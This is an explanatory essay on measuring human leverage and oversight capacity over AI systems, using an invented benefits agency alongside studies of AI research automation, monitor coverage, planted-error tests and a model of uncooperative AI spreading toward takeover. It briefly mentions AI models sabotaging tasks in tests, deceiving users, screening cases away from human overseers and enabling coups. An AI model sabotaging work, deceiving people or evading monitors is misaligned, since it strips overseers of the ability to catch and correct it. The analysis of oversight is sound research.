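Hayward and colleagues considered five candidates for soft variables in their model of a riot. For each, they asked what it meant informally, whether a single number could represent the whole group, whether its values had a clear order, and how to measure it. Sympathy for the riot varied too much between people for a single number, so they modelled sympathetic and unpersuaded people as two separate stocks. They counted violent incidents directly, and kept the strength of the rioters' cause constant at 0.5 because the riot lasted only days. The remaining two, media interest and the rioters' enthusiasm, became soft stocks.

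Each of these stocks fills more slowly as it approaches its maximum and drains by a percentage of its current level. If nothing new happens, media interest halves in about a day. Hayward and colleagues invented units called "Media" and "Enthusiasm", and the model divides each stock by its maximum before using it elsewhere. They borrowed this approach from software engineering, where "data hiding" lets one part of a program use another without access to its internal workings.

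The new model improves on the old one in some ways. It starts with 90 rioters instead of 10, which Burbeck and colleagues had admitted was too low. It also leaves about 20,000 people who never join in, whereas nearly all the sympathisers in the original joined.

But it provides little evidence that enthusiasm or media interest drove the riot. The model already fitted the incident reports with both variables switched off. Hayward and colleagues then introduced the variables gradually, adjusting the model until the variables' curves looked "realistic" and the model fitted the reports again. They had no measurements of either variable to compare with the curves. They list 21 parameter values, and accept that a sensitivity analysis could produce other fits and other stories. Their table also gives 0.01 incidents per rioter per day where their code gives 0.008, so anyone repeating the work would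 have to choose between them.

Hiding a unit keeps the program tidy, but the variable still needs one. Enthusiasm drains at a percentage rate, so it has to be on a ratio scale, yet nobody could say what one unit of it is. Hayward and colleagues compare their approach to how solar physicists infer the Sun's temperature from its radiation. But physicists could already measure temperature on Earth, whereas enthusiasm has no independent scale. Hayward and colleagues also suggest linking media interest to something measurable, such as the length of radio broadcasts, which is more promising because observations could then contradict the model. Their list of questions about each variable is useful with or without hidden units.

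### Staff competence at the agency

The modeller at the agency can now replace "staff competence = 0.7" with a measure that can be checked. (All the figures are still invented.) The modeller measures competence by the share of 200 old claims that the current reviewers decide correctly without AI. The set of claims is fixed, and senior staff have agreed on the right answer to each. Before the agency introduced its AI system, the reviewers got 160 right, or 80 per cent, and the modeller sets that level to 1. Two years later they get 120 right, or 60 per cent, so competence is 60/80, or 0.75.

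Competence is a property of the current group of reviewers, so it can fall when people leave as well as when skills fade without practice. If five of the twenty reviewers score 90 per cent and retire, and five newcomers who score 50 per cent replace them, the group's average falls by 10 percentage points even though no individual's skill has declined. Practice, training and hiring people who are better than the current average all raise competence.

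A score of zero should mean that the reviewers have no ability to assess claims, so the test asks for the exact amount payable, which is very hard to guess. If it asked only whether to approve or refuse each claim, the reviewers could get about half the cases right by guessing. The raw share of correct answers fell by a quarter, from 80 to 60 per cent, but the reviewers' lead over chance would have fallen by two-thirds, from 30 points to 10. If the modeller then reduced the raw share by 2 per cent a month, the simulated reviewers would be doing worse than chance within ten months.

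The agency's scale also has an upper limit of 1.25 (200 divided by 160), because nobody can get more than 200 cases right. The effect of training should therefore shrink as competence approaches this limit, as the inflows in the riot model do near their maximum. Velleman and Wilkinson note that fractions between 0 and 1 don't fit properly into any of Stevens's categories, because they have limits at both ends.

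These choices make the units consistent. On a day without AI, the number of correct decisions equals the number of claims decided, times 0.8, times competence. If competence is 0.75 and the reviewers can decide 300 claims by hand in a day, the model predicts that they will get 180 right. An outage would test this prediction. If senior staff recheck that day's claims and find 240 correct, the reviewers are as good as they were before the AI, and the test cases don't represent their real work.

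Each reviewer can take the test ten cases at a time, with different cases in each round, so that nobody answers from memory. If the eligibility rules change, senior staff have to recheck the set and correct the answers.

The agency should publish the raw share next to the index, because the index was 1 when its staff got one case in five wrong. At another agency, where the share fell from 60 to 57 per cent, competence would be 0.95, even though its reviewers now do slightly worse than this agency's.

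If an agency never tested its staff before introducing AI, it could set its first test result to 1 and state the date, but the index would then miss any skill the staff had already lost. A similar office that still works without AI might provide a better reference point, if the agency can find one.

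## Defining human leverage so that it can be measured

Human leverage is people's power to change what a system does. It is easy to confuse with their welfare, formal authority or participation. Claimants at the invented benefits agency may all get the right money on time even though nobody can change the rules behind the payments. The minister may have the legal right to switch off the AI, which decides 2,000 claims a day, but the reviewers can decide only 300 by hand, so switching it off would leave 1,700 claimants a day without an answer. The reviewers may take part in every decision by approving what the AI decides, without ever changing it.

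A modeller can separate leverage from these other things by asking whether the system would have acted differently if people had wanted something different. The forum essay *human empowerment in an ai society* defines disempowerment as the loss of causal influence by humans "or human-endorsed values", but values can keep their influence after people lose theirs. If an AI system kept to the values people endorsed in 2026 and ignored everything they asked for afterwards, people would no longer have any influence, however well they lived.

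Nobody can rerun history with people wanting different things to see how outcomes would change, so every measure of human leverage is a substitute for that comparison. The main candidates are people's share of the work, their power to settle a decision, how much outcomes respond to their preferences, and how much damage they can do by refusing to cooperate.

### Participation share

The share of work that people still do is the easiest quantity to measure. Statistical offices publish labour's share of national income, which is total pay divided by total income. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They suggest similar measures for corporate decisions and for news and entertainment consumption. Delegation share is the fraction of decisions made without human deliberation.

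AI's share of GDP can move in the wrong direction, falling while firms hand over far more work to AI. If firms buy ten times as much AI work while its price falls to a twentieth, they spend half as much on it as before.

The delegation share depends on what counts as deliberation. The agency's reviewers have 3.6 minutes to check each AI decision, whereas they take 24 minutes to decide a claim by hand. The delegation share is zero if a 3.6-minute check counts as deliberation and 100 per cent if it doesn't.

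Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, has had the same difficulty with its usage data. In early 2025 it classified 57 per cent of use as augmentation, in which a person and Claude work together, and 43 per cent as automation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Axios that the distinction between handing over a task and going back and forth with the model was subtle. Anthropic (2026) later added a measure of how much autonomy users give Claude, which it obtains by asking Claude about anonymised transcripts.

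Measuring human leverage as a share of the work also gives all tasks equal weight, although some set the direction for the rest. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code by May 2026. The report distinguishes carrying out a task from deciding which problems are worth working on, which is the job of the most senior staff.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

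In September 2026 Anthropic published a participation measure for its own research, the R&D Automation Index. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale of automation levels developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

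IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the procedure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

Claude led under 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so over 64 per cent was at AL3, one level below AL4, where Claude counts as leading. If staff gave slightly less direction on many of those AL3 tasks, the share led by Claude could jump without much change in how anyone worked. The share could also stay the same while supervision became a formality, because a task remains at AL4 whether the supervisor reads the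 result closely or glances at it.

Anthropic's models rated work that Anthropic's models had done, so the level could be too high or too low. A grader that was equally lenient in both months wouldn't by itself explain the rise, since the work still had to change for more of it to meet the threshold. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the questions were framed. Those criticisms don't apply directly to the index, which draws on work records, but they give some reason to want an outside check. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators, who could rate a few hundred of the 15,000 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

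The index is good evidence that people at Anthropic have delegated more of their work, but much weaker evidence about their leverage, because it doesn't record whether they could redirect or stop that work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development, and IT之家 reports that the figures would probably change if one happened. We would learn more about leverage from seeing whether AI-led research slowed when people decided it should than we do from the 26 per cent figure.

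### Decisive power

Another approach is to define leverage by who can settle the outcome, regardless of who does the work. Moon and Boudreaux do this in their RAND study using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision. The theory's basic unit is the decisive coalition. *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022) defines this as any group that can enforce its members' unanimous preference between each pair of alternatives. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves.

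Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also identify three ways people lose agency. In disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power. In agenda control, AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide.

The agency's appeals panel can illustrate all of this. It has five seats, and three votes overturn a decision. Suppose the agency replaces some of the human members with AI systems that always vote together.

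| AI seats | AI's share of seats | Minimal decisive coalitions | AI's share of Banzhaf power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10, each of three people | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 10, of which 6 include the AI | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 4: three pair the AI bloc with one person, one has all three people | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 1: the AI bloc | 100% |

Banzhaf power measures how often a voter can change the result. The three people on the panel can vote in eight different ways. The AI bloc, with two seats, settles the case when one or two of them vote to overturn the decision, which happens in six of the eight. Each of these is called a swing. Each person has only two swings, which occur when the other two people vote together and the AI bloc votes the opposite way. The three people therefore have six swings in total, so the AI bloc has 6 of the 12 swings, or 50 per cent of the power with 40 per cent of the seats.

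The AI members' extra power comes from voting together. If the two voted independently, each would have 20 per cent of the power, the same as a person. The agency can check its records to see how often they disagree. Two copies of the same model, given the same file, may rarely disagree.

Each new AI seat in the table replaces one person, but AI's power rises by 20 points, then 30, then 50. Moon and Boudreaux want their metrics to detect this kind of acceleration. The bottom row is also the end state they identify, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. To recognise this state, the modeller needs to know who is in the coalition as well as how many minimal decisive coalitions there are. The original panel of five people would also have only one, consisting of all five, if its decisions had to be unanimous.

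Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions. The details of such requirements would matter. With two AI seats, every decisive coalition still includes at least one person, so the panel would meet a one-person minimum even though the AI bloc already had half the power.

The Banzhaf calculation also treats every combination of votes as equally likely. If one human member always follows the AI, perhaps because the files are long and the hearings are short, the AI bloc decides every case. Its Banzhaf share is still 50 per cent, because that figure depends only on the voting rules.

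### When AI chooses the cases

Suppose claimants file 400 appeals a month, 80 of them against wrong decisions. At first the panel hears all 400. Then, to save time, the agency lets the AI choose which appeals the panel hears. The AI forwards 100, including only 10 of the 80 appeals against wrong decisions. The panel still has three people and two AI seats, and the AI bloc still has 50 per cent of the Banzhaf power. But the panel can now correct at most 10 wrong decisions a month, down from 80.

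This is agenda control, and the panel may not notice it. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the subtlest of the three pathways, because people wouldn't know about the options that the AI had excluded. To find out what it is missing, the panel could hear a random sample of the rejected appeals. On these invented figures, 70 of the 300 rejected appeals concern wrong decisions, so a sample of 60 would contain about 14, or 23 per cent. Only 10 per cent of the appeals the AI forwarded concern wrong decisions, so the screening would be keeping the strongest appeals away from the panel.

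Boudreaux suggests tracking trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task AI handles. Counting the kinds of task would detect the AI's new screening job. The override rate is harder to interpret, because it falls both when the AI improves and when reviewers lose the ability to check its work.

### Responsiveness

Responsiveness comes closest to the original question of what would happen if people wanted something else. The simplest version is how often a system adopts a change when people want it, minus how often it adopts one when they don't.

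Political scientists have tried to measure this for governments. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) took 1,779 survey questions about proposed US policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and recorded whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated that a proposal had an 18 per cent chance of adoption if one in five affluent Americans supported it and a 45 per cent chance if four in five did. Once they controlled for the views of affluent people and interest groups, support among average citizens made almost no difference.

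Critics questioned whether the data could separate the two groups' influence, because average and affluent Americans mostly wanted the same things (the correlation between their preferences was 0.78). Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that the middle class and the rich disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions, and that the rich got their way on 53 per cent of those. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, tried the method on simulated data and found that it could badly underestimate the influence of average citizens.

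Enns (2015) made a different objection in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*. If the two groups' opinions move together, policy can follow what the middle class wants even when only the rich have influence. That may be enough for the middle class's welfare, but it isn't leverage, because it lasts only as long as the rich happen to agree.

The same problem will affect any study of people and AI. A system that usually recommends what people would have chosen anyway looks responsive, so only the disagreements are informative, and there may be few of them. Suppose a claimants' council at the agency has voted on 40 proposed changes. The agency adopted 12 of the 20 that the council supported (60 per cent) and 10 of the 20 that it opposed (50 per cent). Responsiveness is the difference, 10 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about minus 21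 to plus 41.

An AI system is easier to test than a government because a tester can change the preferences it is given and keep everything else the same. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system's behaviour as a social choice function, a rule that turns people's preferences into a decision. It also treats the standard requirements for such rules as matters of degree. One requirement, anonymity, is that the decision shouldn't depend on who holds which preference. A tester could swap two people's preferences in 1,000 trials and count how often the decision changes. This would measure only the AI system, and an agency could still ignore a perfectly responsive system.

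### Whose preferences are they?

All these responsiveness measures assume that people's preferences are their own. If an AI system persuades people to want something and then delivers it, responsiveness looks high. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looks for signs of this kind of influence in ordinary AI use. It counts people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values.

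The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated each type of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers mainly measured the potential for harm, since they could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values or does next. The most common severe risk, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, was the potential to distort someone's view of reality. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of at least one type, compared with under 1 per cent in software development. The researchers found signs that people had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that they had taken actions out of line with their values in 0.018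 per cent. They think these figures are probably underestimates, because people may never realise what happened or may not return to report it.

Over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is weak evidence of accuracy on a four-level scale, where a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Estimates of rare events are also sensitive to false alarms. A rate of 0.076 per cent is about 1,140 conversations out of 1.5 million, and a model that wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000 would produce about 750 false alarms. The researchers warn against treating the results as precise estimates.

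For trends over time, the researchers used another source, more than 500,000 interactions that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers couldn't identify the cause. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, for example, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

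Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so their approval is a poor guide to whether they remain in charge. Approval was above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values, often because they regretted doing so.

*Who's in Charge?* explicitly defines situational disempowerment by outcomes, not capacities. If someone lets Claude write their letter to the council and the letter misstates their position, they count as disempowered, even though they could still write their own. The definition doesn't cover someone who knows what they want but whose government ignores them. The study therefore measures whether people lose their grip on what they believe and want, which could undermine their leverage, but it doesn't measure their power over institutions.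 It also examines each conversation separately, so it can't show whether the same person is becoming more dependent over time.

### Withdrawal power

People can also influence a system by refusing to work for it. This withdrawal power can be measured as the share of the system's normal output that stops when a specified group refuses to cooperate for a specified time. Strikes, outages and drills provide some data.

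Before the agency used AI, it needed about 133 people, each deciding 15 claims a day, to get through its 2,000 daily claims. A strike by 20 of them would have stopped 300 claims a day, or 15 per cent. If all 20 of today's reviewers strike, the AI keeps deciding claims, and the reviewers' withdrawal power is 0 per cent unless the law requires a reviewer to approve each decision before it is valid. With that requirement, the strike stops every claim and their withdrawal power is 100 per cent.

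Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* raises the same concern about whole countries. After a coup, strikes and civil disobedience might fail because the new rulers could replace the strikers, and even their own supporters, with AI workers. If so, estimates based on past strikes would overstate the power of future ones, because past strikers could only be replaced by other people. The effect of a strike also depends on how long it lasts. A law that halts output at the start may no longer do so three months later if the government has repealed it, so a modeller should report the share of output lost after a day, a month and a year.

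People who can stop a system can't necessarily steer it. The electricians who maintain the agency's data centre could halt all 2,000 decisions, but they can't change an eligibility rule unless managers are willing to bargain. Claimants could all refuse to apply, but that would only save the agency money.

A count of decisions also doesn't measure damage to their quality. During a strike the AI would still issue 2,000 decisions a day, but nobody would catch its errors. Claimants would suffer, but measured withdrawal power would be zero until somebody audited the decisions.

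### A stock, or a result of stocks?

A modeller who has chosen a definition still has to decide how leverage changes over time. Leverage can change overnight when the rules change, and a model that treats it as a stock draining by a few per cent a month as AI takes over would miss this. For example, when the appeals panel gets its third AI seat, the people on it go from 50 per cent of the Banzhaf power to none.

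It is usually better to calculate leverage from other stocks, such as skills, legal rights and ownership. Suppose the staff's leverage is the share of the AI's decisions that they can take back and decide themselves. The limit is either the number of claims the law lets them take back or the number they have the skill and time to decide, whichever is smaller. If the law allows all 2,000 but the staff can manage 300, their leverage is 15 per cent. If they lose practice and can manage only 200, it falls to 10 per cent. If a new law then lets them take back only 100, it falls to 5 per cent, and more training will not raise it.

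This approach also avoids counting a loss twice. If the model already includes declining skill and also gives leverage its own monthly decline, the same loss of practice may reduce leverage through both. A separate leverage stock can also shrink in the simulation while nobody's skills, rights or property have changed, so the modeller has no real-world change to look for. One possible exception is people's willingness to challenge a decision, which could be its own stock because it builds up with success and fades with disappointment.

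Modelling the underlying stocks lets us ask whether a loss can be reversed. MIT describes a model in which AI that acts on people's behalf reduces their own efforts to learn. Those efforts maintain a shared stock of general knowledge, which reaches a tipping point if it falls too low. Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss of agency might be permanent: the AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many organisations would be costly. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires them to maintain expertise and institutional knowledge. The agency would run this test by switching the AI off for a day.

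### Why one number is hard to defend

Suppose a ministry wants one figure for human leverage in the agency. On the invented numbers, people's share of participation is 0 per cent if a short check doesn't count as deciding. They have 50 per cent of the Banzhaf power on the panel, a responsiveness of 10 points and a withdrawal power of zero, so the average is 15. If a new law requires a reviewer's approval for every decision, withdrawal power rises to 100 per cent and the average to 40, although nobody has gained any power to change the eligibility rules. An economy-wide figure would require repeating this calculation for thousands of organisations and also combining quite different domains.

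A single index of human leverage also doesn't show who holds it. Forethought describes a head of state who uses loyal AI systems to take over a country. That ruler is human, so an index of human leverage over the state could stay at 100 per cent while everyone else lost theirs. Gilens and Page at least separated affluent citizens from average ones. A modeller of disempowerment needs a similar breakdown, and the obvious groups to start with are workers, voters and owners.

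Averaging across domains also assumes that influence in one makes up for its loss in another. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing influence over the economy can also weaken people's influence over the state. The average could look stable for years if a gain in one domain offset a loss in another, even as that loss began to weaken influence elsewhere.

The agency could publish a narrower figure that is much easier to defend, such as the share of wrong benefit decisions that claimants get reversed within a month of appealing. It could estimate this share from a random sample that includes appeals the AI rejected, and anyone who doubted the figure could recheck the sample.

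## Measuring the capacity to oversee AI systems

Oversight capacity depends on both the number of reviewers and how long each check takes. Suppose the invented agency's 20 reviewers have enough time to spend 3.6 minutes on each of the AI's 2,000 daily decisions, but a proper check takes 6 minutes. They can then properly check only 1,200 decisions a day. If a proper check catches 70 per cent of errors, and unchecked decisions are wrong as often as checked ones, the reviewers catch 42 per cent of all errors.

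| | 2,000 decisions a day | 4,000 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 20 | 20 |
| Reviewer hours a day | 120 | 120 |
| Checks a day, at 6 minutes each | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Share of decisions checked | 60% | 30% |
| Share of errors caught | 42% | 21% |

When the number of decisions doubles, the share of errors caught halves. Headcount, the usual proxy for oversight, doesn't change.

### From catching errors to correcting them

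A reviewer who notices an error may still fail to correct it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food assistance, models the two steps separately. The AI flags 80 per cent of the errors it could detect, and reviewers correct 80 per cent of those, so 64 per cent of the detectable errors are corrected. Failed corrections still take reviewers' time. With a correction rate of 60 per cent, 17 jurisdictions met the study's target by checking only what the AI flagged, compared with 21 at a rate of 100 per cent. Varying the AI's detection rate instead produced the same two totals, so on these assumptions correction mattered about as much as detection.

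The share of errors corrected also depends on the reviewers' authority. If the agency's reviewers can reverse a decision only before the money goes out, and that covers 80 per cent of the errors they catch, they correct 34 per cent of all errors instead of 42. The agency can record this authority by listing what reviewers may do without asking anyone, such as reversing one decision, pausing one type of claim or switching off the AI.

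The last part is time to correction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides it into the time from the AI's action to a flag, from the flag to a review, and from the review to a fix. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, but OpenAI took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. A measure that ended when the review began would have missed about nine-tenths of the delay. At the agency, a faulty rule that causes 40 wrong decisions on claims a day and takes ten working days to fix will cause 400 in total, even if a reviewer notices it on the first morning.

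### Stocks and load

Trained reviewers are a stock: hiring and training add to it, and resignations reduce it. Their tools are also a stock, as is the agency's file of documented failures, which grows as reviewers record new mistakes and goes out of date when the agency replaces its AI system. The share of decisions checked is a ratio of capacity to load rather than a stock, so it can drop from 60 to 30 per cent overnight if the load doubles.

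The share of an AI's decisions that people check can fall even while every oversight resource grows. For example, an agency might have 20 reviewers who check 60 per cent of an AI's decisions. If the number of reviewers grows by 20 per cent a year while the number of decisions doubles, the share checked falls to 36 per cent after one year and 22 per cent after two, even though the agency then has about 29 reviewers.

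The review load also depends on how a system makes mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the second 29.6 per cent. At 2,000 decisions a day, people would have to review 784 decisions for the first system and 592 for the second.

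Flags that arrive faster than people can review them form a backlog, which is also a stock. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which people review about 50. At that pace, an incident that sent 5,000 flags to human reviewers would take 100 weeks to clear, although a company could presumably speed up in an emergency. Automated filters and AI summaries narrow down the flags before people review them, so the small share reviewed doesn't prove that oversight is weak. But Anthropic says it hasn't extensively evaluated the summarising and human review steps, so outsiders can't tell how many serious cases those steps miss.

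### Planted errors

The agency's test with planted errors has precedents in other fields. US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the examiners already know. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant flaws too, and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Companies have begun to test their monitors this way, but according to the report nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

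The result depends heavily on which errors the testers choose. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had changed some of the ratings to be wrong. The experts caught 29 per cent of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41 per cent at three points and 55 per cent at four, so the overall figure of 44 per cent partly reflects the mix of error sizes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Every AI reviewer missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may not share this weakness, but the agency should still remove documents from some test files as well as change figures in others.

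Detection rates also depend on how much effort reviewers can spend. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught 32 per cent of planted errors when it could look up one figure and all of them when it could look up nine. A detection rate should therefore always be reported with the time or effort allowed. Reviewers who suspect a test may also try harder than usual, which would inflate the measured rate.

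The agency also needs to count false alarms. The experts in *EduPanel* objected to 10 per cent of the AI's correct ratings. If the agency's reviewers do the same and 5 per cent of the AI's decisions are wrong, their 1,200 daily checks cover 60 wrong decisions and 1,140 correct ones, and they raise 42 justified alarms and 114 false ones. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to resolve, that uses 39 of their 120 hours. If the 6 minutes per check don't already include this work, they have time for only about 906 checks a day, and the share of the AI's errors they catch falls from 42 to 32 per cent.

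### Evidence on reviewers' attention

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In two of the six, the code contained a planted defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants had been warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 per cent. When they failed to fix it, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases, so asking reviewers how sure they are won't show how often they catch defects.

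Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code, so the difference doesn't show how much spending longer on checks would help. Participants were not typing for 62 per cent of the time in successful tasks, compared with 43 per cent in the others, so the share of time spent typing would be a misleading measure of diligence.

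Participants resolved half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, which is too few to rely on. But if vigilance does fade that quickly, occasionally planting an error would measure attention without doing much to maintain it.

Only seven of the participants were advanced programmers, and they resolved 57 per cent of the defects, so the overall rate may not apply to professional reviewers. Other studies also suggest that people approve too readily. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agent had been secretly assigned an option to favour. People chose that option 86 per cent of the time, though we would need to know how often they would have chosen it anyway. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues,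 2026) found that people missed small but important errors in an AI agent's work. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. A tool like that could still raise the agency's capacity, because reviewers who work faster at the same detection rate can do more checks a day.

The evidence on loss of skill, which Mitchell and colleagues review, is harder to put into a model. The agency's model needs a monthly rate of loss, which a single-session experiment like the one by Dissanayake and colleagues can't supply. The agency could measure that rate by repeating its own test on old claims every few months. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, recommends regular practice without AI, much as pilots have to practise flying without autopilot.

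### Checking approved decisions again

Planted errors test only for the mistakes that managers thought of. To find others, senior staff can re-decide a random sample of the claims whose decisions the reviewers approved. Suppose that in a month of 20 working days the reviewers check 24,000 decisions, correctly reverse 840 and approve the other 23,160. Senior staff re-decide 600 of the approved claims and find 18 wrong, or 3 per cent. That implies about 695 missed errors in total, so the reviewers caught 840 of roughly 1,535, or 55 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 44 to 66 per cent, which is below the 70 per cent catch rate measured with planted errors.

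Senior staff should decide each claim before they see the AI's answer, because people are more likely to agree with an answer they have already seen. They should also sample the 800 decisions a day that nobody checks, to find out whether those are wrong more often.

### The EleutherAI model

*Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), a post by the AI research group EleutherAI, tries to model oversight capacity for AI development as a whole. The model tracks whether monitoring and correction keep up as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors.

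The model expresses AI labour as a ratio to the human labour that currently goes into building AI. The ratio starts at 0.2. At a ratio of 1, removing the AI would roughly halve the rate of progress. The model divides AI labour into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work is behaviour that would be flagged by a sufficiently mature later audit of the same AI model in the same setting. Strictly, the behaviour must also tend to reproduce itself in later AI systems.

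Coverage, the share of misbehaviour that monitoring reaches, is m/(m + e), where m is the stock of monitors, audits and corrections, and e is the stock of ways to fail that they don't cover. If m and e both start at 1, coverage is 50 per cent. If m then doubles while e quadruples, coverage falls to 2/(2 + 4), or 33 per cent, just as the agency's coverage fell while it was hiring. Neither stock has a natural unit, so EleutherAI sets today's m to 1 and uses only the ratio. Like the agency, the model separates detection from correction, by dividing m into problems people have documented and problems they have fixed. On the central estimates, monitoring initially covers half of all misbehaviour, but fixes cover only about 28 per cent.

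### Weak proxies and a sensitive result

The uncooperative share starts at 5 per cent, which is an observed rate of 2.5 per cent divided by coverage of 50 per cent. The observed rate draws on OpenAI's monitoring of ordinary use for deception and on simulated tests in which Google DeepMind's models sabotaged 2 to 3 per cent of tasks. EleutherAI had no direct estimate of coverage, so it used experiments in which monitors caught between 30 and 90 per cent of hidden side tasks, and cybersecurity figures showing that organisations detect about 43 per cent of breaches themselves. The starting share would be 8.3 per cent if coverage were 30 per cent, and 2.8 per cent if coverage were 90 per cent.

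Two other important inputs are leakage, the rate at which cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative AI, and self-propagation, how effectively uncooperative AI reproduces itself. EleutherAI calculates leakage by assuming that today's uncooperative share is stable and that AI developers have the same leakage rate as human developers. It sets self-propagation equal to that of cooperative AI, for lack of strong evidence either way. It says that these two inputs, along with coverage and several others, are "informed only by weak proxies and broad theoretical arguments". The evidence for the fix rate is stronger. Across five of Anthropic's published model reports, audit scores for known misbehaviour halved about every four months, though these scores don't measure how often the misbehaviour occurs.

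The input with the weakest evidence is the fraction of intercepted work that is lost instead of redone. EleutherAI tried values from 0 to 1 and the results barely changed, so, by Forrester's argument about ranges, nobody needs to measure it better. The other inputs matter much more. On the central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25 per cent, but changing one assumption can bring it below EleutherAI's 10 per cent threshold for high risk.

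| Change to the central estimates | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Half the leakage | Just under 10% |
| Self-propagation more than 30% weaker | Below 10% |
| Three times the monitoring effort | Below 10% |
| Six times the fix rate | Below 10% |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself | About 1.5% |

In the other direction, a fix rate below the central estimate leads to complete takeover. The last row of the table is especially important because the model treats all misbehaviour as self-propagating, which EleutherAI acknowledges isn't true today. The 25 per cent figure therefore depends on a guess about how AI will change.

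EleutherAI calls the 10 per cent line "somewhat arbitrary", but moving it would make only a modest difference. When EleutherAI drew seven of the inputs at random, 35 per cent of the runs stayed below 10 per cent and 12 per cent of the rest settled between 10 and 20 per cent, so a 20 per cent line would raise the proportion of safe runs to about 43 per cent. A bigger problem is that the model assumes cooperative AI greatly outnumbers uncooperative AI, and EleutherAI considers it less informative above the 10 per cent line. The central result of 25 per cent is above that line, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

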